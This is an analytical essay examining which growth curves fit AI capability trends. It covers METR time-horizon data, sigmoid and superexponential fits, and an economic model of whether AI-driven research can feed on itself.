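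The exponential in this example comes from the heights and dates of the components. If all the curves had the same height, the sum would be close to a straight line. If the heights doubled while the intervals halved, it would be close to a hyperbola. If the heights rose and then fell, it could trace a larger S-curve, as Modis proposed. The claim that growth consists of S-curves is therefore compatible with every rising curve, and it makes no predictions without a rule that sets the heights and dates.

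Fitting the components to data does not solve this problem. Each logistic has a height, a midpoint and a steepness, so five of them have 15 parameters. With 20 annual observations, that leaves only five degrees of freedom to test the fit. The method also tends to produce components that are artifacts of the fitting. Logistic fits to noisy data usually underestimate the ceiling, as Modis found in his own work, and when growth passes the estimated ceiling, the analyst can add another curve. Ge and colleagues fitted a product of two S-curves to METR's data on AI, which leaves the analyst similar room for choice.

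The claim can be tested if the analyst identifies the components separately, for example with sales data for each generation of a product, instead of inferring them from bends in the total. In a self-similar series, the ratio between successive heights should also be constant, and so should the ratio between successive intervals. Someone who has seen the first three curves in the example should be able to forecast that the next one will add 8 and reach its midpoint at time 3. If the ratios change from one component to the next, the growth is not self-similar, though it may still come in waves.

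### Log-periodic curves

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues apply a different self-similar curve to financial bubbles. It combines growth towards a critical date T with oscillations that become faster as T approaches:

ln(price) = A + (T − t)^m·[B + C·cos(ω·ln(T − t) − φ)]

Because the cosine contains the logarithm of the remaining time, the time left before T shrinks by a constant factor from one peak to the next. If that factor is 2, the peaks might come 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before T. The pattern repeats only when the remaining time shrinks by that factor, whereas an ordinary power law keeps its form under any change of scale.

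The curve has seven adjustable parameters, and financial prices contain many irregular oscillations for it to fit. Its published forecasts include a clear success and a clear failure. In January 1999, Anders Johansen and Sornette predicted that Japan's Nikkei index would rise by about half within a year, and it gained about 37% in 1999. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that the American stock market would resume a severe decline lasting into 2004, but the S&P 500 rose by about 26% in 2003. Two forecasts are too few to establish the method's reliability, which would require a complete record of advance forecasts, including false alarms, and a comparison with a simple rule such as assuming that the recent trend will continue.

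### Tests that could fail

A self-similar pattern should hold over several decades (successive factors of ten). The same data can cover many decades of one quantity and few of another. Kaplan's scaling law for language models spans at least five decades of model size, but with an exponent of 0.076 the loss falls only by a factor of 2.4. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, with 53 dimensions, the regions into which the network divides the data become only about 20% narrower over that range. So even if the theory is right, a long line on a plot of loss against parameters is very little evidence that the data look the same at every resolution.

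The exponent should also follow from a measurement made before anyone fits the learning curve, and that measurement has to be precise enough that the prediction could be shown wrong. Sharma and Kaplan's experiments with artificial tasks met this standard, but the skill counts for Pythia did not.

The most informative test is to change the training data. Suppose there are 100 situations, and the kth occurs naturally with a frequency proportional to 1/k². Hutter's memorising learner trains either on situations drawn at these natural frequencies or on all situations equally often. The evaluation uses the natural frequencies in both cases.

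| Training examples | Error after training on natural frequencies | Error after training on equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3% | 37% |
| 400 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 1,600 | 1.1% | 0.00001% |

The learner and the test are the same in both columns, but equal training frequencies change an approximate power law into an exponential. Novikov calculates the best training frequencies for such a learner. With few examples, it should train on common situations even more often than they occur naturally and leave out the rarest. As the number of examples grows, the best frequencies approach equality.

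This kind of experiment could distinguish explanations based on tasks from those based on geometry. If rare skills cause the power law, changing how often they appear should change its exponent. Raising b from 0.4 to 1 makes skill frequencies fall more steeply with rank, which leaves less to learn in the tail, so the exponent for data should rise from 0.29 to 0.5. If the exponent comes from the dimension of the data, showing the same examples in different proportions should leave it roughly unchanged, because the network still has to cover the same surface.

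Developers choose the mixture of text on which they train language models, so they could try this, but nobody has a reliable list of the skills that each text requires. If the explanation based on skills is correct, a scaling law also describes one mixture of training data, and anyone who uses it to make forecasts about larger models assumes that the mixture will stay the same.

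## Which curve AI progress has followed over calendar time

Most claims that AI capabilities grow exponentially over calendar time rest on METR's time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to horizons that rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

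METR also tried other curves. According to Ge and colleagues, a linear increase and a hyperbola both fitted substantially worse than the exponential. Linear growth from 2 seconds to 110 minutes would put the horizon at about 73 minutes when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but models of that generation had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR also fitted a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future, so the curve was almost exponential over the observed range. METR gave no figures for that fit.

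The data already contained signs of acceleration. o3 lay further above the exponential trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

### Shorter doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks the doubling time was about 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

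In March, METR corrected its fitting procedure by removing a penalty on steep success curves. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, so METR had overestimated the task length at which the strongest models succeed 50% of the time. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The correction hardly affects the trend. In a 600-day series with a doubling time of 89 days, lowering the last horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling out of nearly seven, which raises the average doubling time to about 93 days.

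*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) was METR's next update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes tasks whose results a computer can check, and may not hold for other work.

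### The doubling-time test

If the horizon followed a power law in time, h = c·(t − t₀)^k, a doubling that starts at time t would take

D = (t − t₀)·(2^(1/k) − 1)

Under a power law, the doubling time would grow in proportion to the time since the starting date, t₀. If growth started at the beginning of 2017, a power law through GPT-2's 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes has an exponent of about 5.9. Its doublings take about three months in early 2019 and about a year in 2025. An earlier starting date makes the lengthening more gradual, but no starting date makes doublings shorter over time.

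The measured doubling times became shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's three figures also show shorter doubling times, but they are not successive measurements, because all three include the models released since 2024.

The measured rate of progress depends on the time window and the tasks. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts METR's doubling time from 131 to 89 days, so a forecaster who picks the later start after seeing the chart partly determines the result. When METR changed its task set in January, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Even using the smaller fall, the ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4, or 1.25 doublings,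 although neither model had changed.

Doubling times estimated over short windows are especially unreliable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks apart, and their horizons of 293 and 719 minutes imply a doubling time of about 56 days. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 431 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays at 293 minutes, the doubling time becomes about 131 days.

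Almost all of this difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. Progress between two models can therefore look very fast or ordinary depending on their results on a handful of tasks.

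### Errors at the edge of the task set

METR's January set had no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the long end of a strong model's success curve, and failures on easy tasks can affect the estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The altered results were strictly better, but they produced a steeper curve, which reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

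The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and that 80% of the estimates it uses for tasks nobody has timed are within a factor of 4. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded lengths are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models and exaggerates recent acceleration. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. By this estimate, the noise had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, but correcting for it would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

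Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only and the noise correction. Using that figure instead of 12 hours for the last model in a 700-day series would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 105 days, which is still much shorter than the 196 days for the full series.

An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human completed. Each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

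ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. This would counteract the bias from overestimated task lengths.

These checks make it unlikely that measurement error alone explains why the doubling time has shortened since 2019. An ordinary power law in calendar time therefore describes the horizon poorly. But the doubling-time test does not show whether the doubling time keeps shortening or whether the trend changed once, around 2024, from a slower exponential to a faster one.

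### Different trends through the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used a single statistical model to fit four alternative trends in AI ability over time to METR's data: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but Moss gave each task its own difficulty, centred on a value that rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Each AI's ability was measured on the same scale as task difficulty.

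All four fitted about equally well. Moss compared them with a form of leave-one-out validation that adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each model gave to the omitted results. The four totals differed by at most about 6 points. The forecasts differed by years:

| Trend in ability | Mean date for a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Mean date for a 125-year horizon (95% interval) | Average doubling time between them |
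|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | 4.4 months |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | 2.7 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | 2.4 months |

Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.5 doublings, so the last column is the time between the two dates divided by 10.5. The saturating curve almost never reaches even the one-month horizon. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, for the straight line, which represents exponential growth of the horizon.

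Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The fitted date was practically the same as the one assumed before seeing the data, so the results contained no information about it. They neither support a singularity nor rule one out.

The main comparison used only METR's newer data. A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data and found that the scores differed by only about 3 points. But the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth trend described well, and Moss did not fit a trend with a break.

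The forecast date depends less on the required success rate than on the shape of the trend. For a randomly chosen task at 80% success, Moss's mean date for a 125-year horizon is August 2034 with the straight line and December 2030 with the quadratic, a gap of almost four years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each date by one to two years. METR researchers disputed how low the 80% horizons were. For the latest model in the analysis, which they took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave a horizon of about 5 minutes and METR's gave 42. That disagreement changes the starting level but has little effect on the growth rate.

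### What "power law" means in these comparisons

Moss's power law describes ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI also took the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting its eight curves. In both cases, the curve's name describes the logarithm, and the horizon itself can follow a quite different curve.

| Curve for ability or log horizon | Formula | Growth of the horizon itself |
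|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Exponential |
| Quadratic, with c above 0 | a + bt + ct² | Superexponential, always finite |
| Power law, with p above 1 | a + b·(t + t₀)^p | Superexponential, always finite |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential, always finite |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |
| Logarithm | a + k·ln t | Ordinary power law |

Neither study fitted the curve in the last row, so the success of a "power law" in either is evidence for growth faster than exponential, not slower. Moss's version allowed p below 1, which would have meant subexponential growth, but the data did not support that. Epoch AI required p to be above 1.

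### One change of pace

Epoch AI applied its curves to four measures: the ECI, METR's log horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The expanding-window tests started with the models available in January 2024 for METR's data and in June 2024 for the ECI.

Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to other models gave the best forecasts of the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For the horizon, the two lines correspond to one exponential followed by a faster one. Several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast individual measures well.

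Epoch AI checked the result by preparing the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same each time. One version used only models that set a new record, another used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two converted the records to daily values so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line forecast it best. Models get only five attempts at working code on WeirdML and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for these conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. But the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not reveal a change of pace even if there was one.

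Epoch AI warns that the line between reasoning models and other models is blurred. Within a few months, developers began to train with more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and use more compute for each answer. The tests show when the pace of progress changed, but they cannot separate the effects of these practices.

### A jump or a steeper slope

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and studied its internal capability index, which is separate from Epoch's ECI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

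METR said this might overstate the acceleration because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The published data can be read in more than one way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A jump alone does not fit when the unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) left out the smaller Sonnet models and fitted a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

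These readings lead to different forecasts for the next two years. If progress jumped once and then continued at the old slope, those years would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the slope is now 1.63 times as steep, they would bring 3.3 years' worth, and if it is 1.9 times as steep, 3.8. Since the faster period had lasted only a year, a few more models could change which reading fits best.

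### The case for a sigmoid

Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from METR's earlier data. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models, the last of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is in June 2025.

The two groups measured errors differently. Kwa and colleagues applied least squares to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every model equal weight, while Ge and colleagues applied it to the horizon itself. With the second method, missing a horizon of two and a half hours by 20% is an error of 30 minutes, but overestimating GPT-2's 2-second horizon tenfold is an error of only 18 seconds. Squaring makes the first error count 10,000 times as much as the second. The fitted sigmoid therefore mainly describes the last year or two of data, where growth looked roughly linear on ordinary axes.

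Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential on the data used for fitting. METR did not fit its curve to minimise that kind of error, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways is unfair.

Their second model, with separate sigmoids for base and reasoning abilities, puts the inflection point for base abilities at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They explain the long exponential as a series of technologies that multiply each other's effects, with each new one taking off as the previous one levels off. To support this idea, they proved a theorem about a product of k sigmoids spaced evenly in time:

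f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

At first, every factor grows as e^x, so the product grows as e^(kx). After the last inflection point, at x = kα, the product stays between ¼ and 1. In between, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

Differentiating the logarithm gives a relative growth rate of k − x/α, which falls by 1 each time another sigmoid passes its inflection point. A doubling takes 0.17 units of time if four technologies are still growing, 0.23 if three are, 0.35 if two are and 0.69 if only one is.

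In the theorem, doubling times lengthen as each technology levels off, whereas METR's became shorter between 2019 and 2025. The model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can avoid this conflict because its reasoning curve can be steeper than its base curve. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies, which guarantees a plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will level off without another major breakthrough, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely one is.

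### Later models and the fitted ceiling

The simple sigmoid predicts a ceiling on time horizons, which can be checked against later models. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's value at its midpoint, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the ceiling is probably near four hours.

METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 was already above the simple sigmoid's ceiling of about four hours, although the estimate's 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was three times the ceiling. Even with both adjustments, the figure of 5 hours 20 minutes is above it. The trend in Nguyen and Fithian's chart was still exponential with Claude Mythos included. The simple sigmoid has therefore failed, unless METR's newer tasks greatly inflate the horizons.

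The model with two sigmoids has not yet been tested as clearly. If base abilities had nearly levelled off by June 2026, the horizon could at most roughly double after that. If it instead kept doubling every four months, it would reach this limit in October 2026 and twice the limit in February 2027. METR's November update is some evidence against a plateau, but it used new tasks, so a fair comparison requires scoring models from before and after June on the same set.

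Astral Codex Ten ranks the sigmoid forecast first in a list of mistaken predictions of levelling off, ahead of the solar power scenarios. It shows that the next model released after the analysis was far above the projected curve. The post argues that anyone predicting a plateau should either model the underlying factors, such as data centre growth and better algorithms, or explain why Lindy's law should not apply. For a trend dating from 2019, that law gives a median of about seven more years.

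That figure depends on when the trend began, which the post's rule defines as the last time the trend changed. If the pace changed in early 2024, the faster trend was only about two years old in early 2026, and the same formula gives a 50% chance of a change within two years, instead of 22%. That change could also be another acceleration. The rule is therefore a reasonable argument against being sure that a plateau is imminent, but it is much weaker support for expecting seven more years at the current pace.

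Ge and colleagues had proposed this kind of test, writing that as more data arrived, researchers should check which models had forecast progress more accurately. Their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the stronger title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract they repeat that the inflection point has passed, but say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous forecast. Moss's comparison supports that more modest claim but not the title, since a saturating curve fitted those data about as well as an exponential.

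### If each doubling is shorter than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will automate programming. In its model, each doubling of the horizon takes a constant d times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months and d is 0.92, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.92) = 50 months.

The model applies this assumption to effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, rather than directly to time. The two versions agree as long as effective compute grows exponentially.

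The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling that takes 4 months. A working month is 167 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon reached | d = 0.92 | d = 1 | d = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 14 months | 15 months | 17 months |
| One working year | 23 months | 30 months | 38 months |
| 125 working years | 35 months | 57 months | 101 months |

The choice of d hardly affects the forecast for a one-month horizon, but it changes the forecast for a 125-year horizon by more than five years.

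Past data cannot determine d this precisely. If the horizon doubles six times in two years, a curve with d = 0.92 and an exponential that agree at both ends differ by only about 30% after one year, while the estimate of a single model's horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Estimates of d also depend on the years chosen. The fall in doubling time from 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025 implies a d of roughly 0.85. But *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time in April 2026 at 4 to 4.5 months, or about 120 to 140 days, which implies a d close to 1 since 2025. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither calculation is reliable.

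One argument for a ratio below 1 is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may require new skills in planning and noticing mistakes, while an AI that can already manage a one-year project may need few additional skills for a two-year project. If a system could recover from any mistake it made, its success rate might stay above 50% however long the task was. Its horizon would then be infinite at a finite level of ability, and doublings would have to shorten on the way there. Separately, doublings might shorten because AI speeds up its own development.

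An infinite horizon on this measure would mean only that task length no longer limited the system, not that its ability was infinite. The unit may therefore become useless before anything dramatic happens. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an AI that can automate coding, or whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he required from three years to one year at 80% success because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by more than six months. Lifland and colleagues also note strong disagreement about how superexponential the trend should be, and have added forecasts based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.

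The main argument against a ratio below 1 is that a single change, rather than continuing acceleration, explains the shorter doubling times since 2019, as in Epoch AI's two straight lines. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute, because developers can increase that spending much faster than their total budget only while its share is small.

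Evidence from ordinary work also gives little support for the idea that doubling times are getting shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each group at its geometric midpoint and assume the same type of success curve as METR, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. That is a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's, although the horizons themselves are much shorter than METR's.

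By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two groups of tasks are too few to make that figure reliable, but it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. In METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at the same pace. If they now grow at different rates on real work, the doubling ratio may also depend on how reliable the work has to be.

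## Measuring whether progress feeds on itself

Researchers cannot tell from fits to METR's chart whether doubling times will keep shrinking, but they can measure the process that produces the trend. AI systems now do part of AI research, so better systems may speed up the development of their successors. Researchers can estimate the strength of this feedback from research budgets, staff productivity and the growth of software efficiency.

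### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple model of how research effort turns into technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ

A is the level of software, defined so that A doubles when developers need half as much training compute for the same performance. R is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and the compute for experiments. The exponent λ reflects the returns to more effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage gain from a given amount of effort.

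Suppose money, chips and people make R grow exponentially at a rate n, regardless of A. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−β)·R^λ. This rate is constant only when rising effort offsets rising difficulty, which happens when software grows at a rate of (λ/β)·n. With λ = β = 1 and effort tripling every year, software that starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year reaches 1.9, 4.6, 12.8, 37 and 111 after one to five years. It grows by factors of 1.9, 2.4, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0 in those years. Progress therefore speeds up for several years and then settles into an exponential, even though no AI does any research.

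If AI supplies all the effort, so that R is proportional to A, the exponents add and the research equation becomes the general growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then a power law if λ is less than β, exponential if they are equal, and hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. In the table, β is 1 and each path starts at the same growth rate.

| λ | p | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | Year 4 |
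|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 10.6 | 56 | none (infinite at year 2.9) |

The ratio λ/β determines whether p is above or below 1, but not by how much. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, p is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, the ratio is the same, but p is 1.02 and each doubling takes only 1.4% less time.

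### Estimating the returns to research

If software has grown at a steady rate, the formula for outside effort lets us estimate λ/β as that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both software and effort have tripled each year, which puts λ/β at the boundary value of 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the ratio is probably above 1. It measures effort by the number of human researchers and assumes that software efficiency doubles about every 6 months, a compromise between two figures. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14, but this leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower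 profit margins.

Other estimates of software progress vary even more. Cunningham et al. take their threefold yearly gain from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho et al., 2024). Parker Whitfill et al. (2025) estimated a gain of 3.5-fold a year for all software, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach et al. (2025) found that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The table shows the λ/β that each estimate implies if effort triples every year.

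| Estimate | Yearly gain in software | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5× | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Forethought | 4× | 1.3 |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 2.1 |

These estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the denominator, growth in research effort, is uncertain too. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in software would imply a ratio of 1.6. Companies publish total headcount but not the number of researchers, and nobody outside knows how they divide spending between salaries, experiments and running AI systems. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

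The method also counts any improvement that training compute cannot explain as software progress. It therefore attributes gains from better data to better algorithms, even if a company bought the data and discovered nothing. The formula holds only while growth is steady, so it is least reliable when AI starts to change the pace of growth.

A more direct method is to record how much work each improvement takes. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% gain, an estimate METR considers very uncertain. At that rate, a 33-fold speedup, or about 350 successive gains of 1%, would take some 5,600 hours.

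Comparing how long early and late improvements took could show the value of β, but an average of 16 hours does not. If λ is 1, the work needed for another 1% grows as A^β. The last 1% would then have taken 33 times as long as the first if β = 1, and the same time if β = 0.

### Whether fixed compute blocks the loop

AI systems can supply more ideas and more code, but experiments run on chips, which take years to design and manufacture. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

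How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Let L be research labour, E experimental compute and R research effort, with L and E both starting at 1. If R = √(L·E), increasing labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by 10. If R = 2/(1/L + 1/E), the same increase multiplies effort by only 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute from changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

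Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In both formulas, if L and E each double whenever software efficiency doubles, R doubles, and the bottleneck disappears.

That reply works only if algorithms keep improving without larger training runs. They may not, because most of the gains in Gundlach's figures appeared at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = T·min(A, T), where T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work at a fixed scale.

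Training time is another limit, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten training as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds in its model that once research is very productive, the length of the development cycle limits how fast feedback can amplify progress.

### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

AI does not yet supply all research effort, so R grows proportionally less than A. If R grows as A^s, then p = 1 + λs − β, and p exceeds 1 when the strength of the loop, (λ/β)·s, exceeds 1. At a strength of 1 or more, AI could maintain or accelerate progress without growth in staff or compute.

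Cunningham and colleagues split s into two parts. The first is the effect of software on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. From the relationship between index scores and training compute, they estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points. They could not measure the second part, the effect of capability on research, so they calculated how large it would have to be for progress to feed on itself. If λ/β = 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

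For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed AI gave engineers no speedup at the start of this period. Near the end, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, which would make the loop's strength about 0.56. But they think the self-reported fourfold gain is very likely too high.

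In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates from the data available in September that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 1.8 times. The choice of productivity figure alone could explain much of this gap. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and with those figures the same calculation implies that the loop would need to be 3.6 to 7 times stronger. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

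Spending data also suggest a weak loop. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the share they spend on running AI researchers shows how much a small increase in AI labour adds to research. Older estimates suggest that one index point is worth running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. For a point to raise total research effort by 15%, running AI researchers would have to take up half to all of the research budget. In an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), median AI spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day in late August. That is about $150,000 over a working year, probably well below what such a researcher earns.

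The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that λ/β is 1. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the ratio would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But tenfold growth fits poorly with the observed gains in the index. Combined with a fourfold yearly increase in training compute, it should have raised the index by about 24 points a year, while threefold growth implies about 16. The leading models gained 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 17 a year.

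The average since early 2025 may also hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the laboratories report

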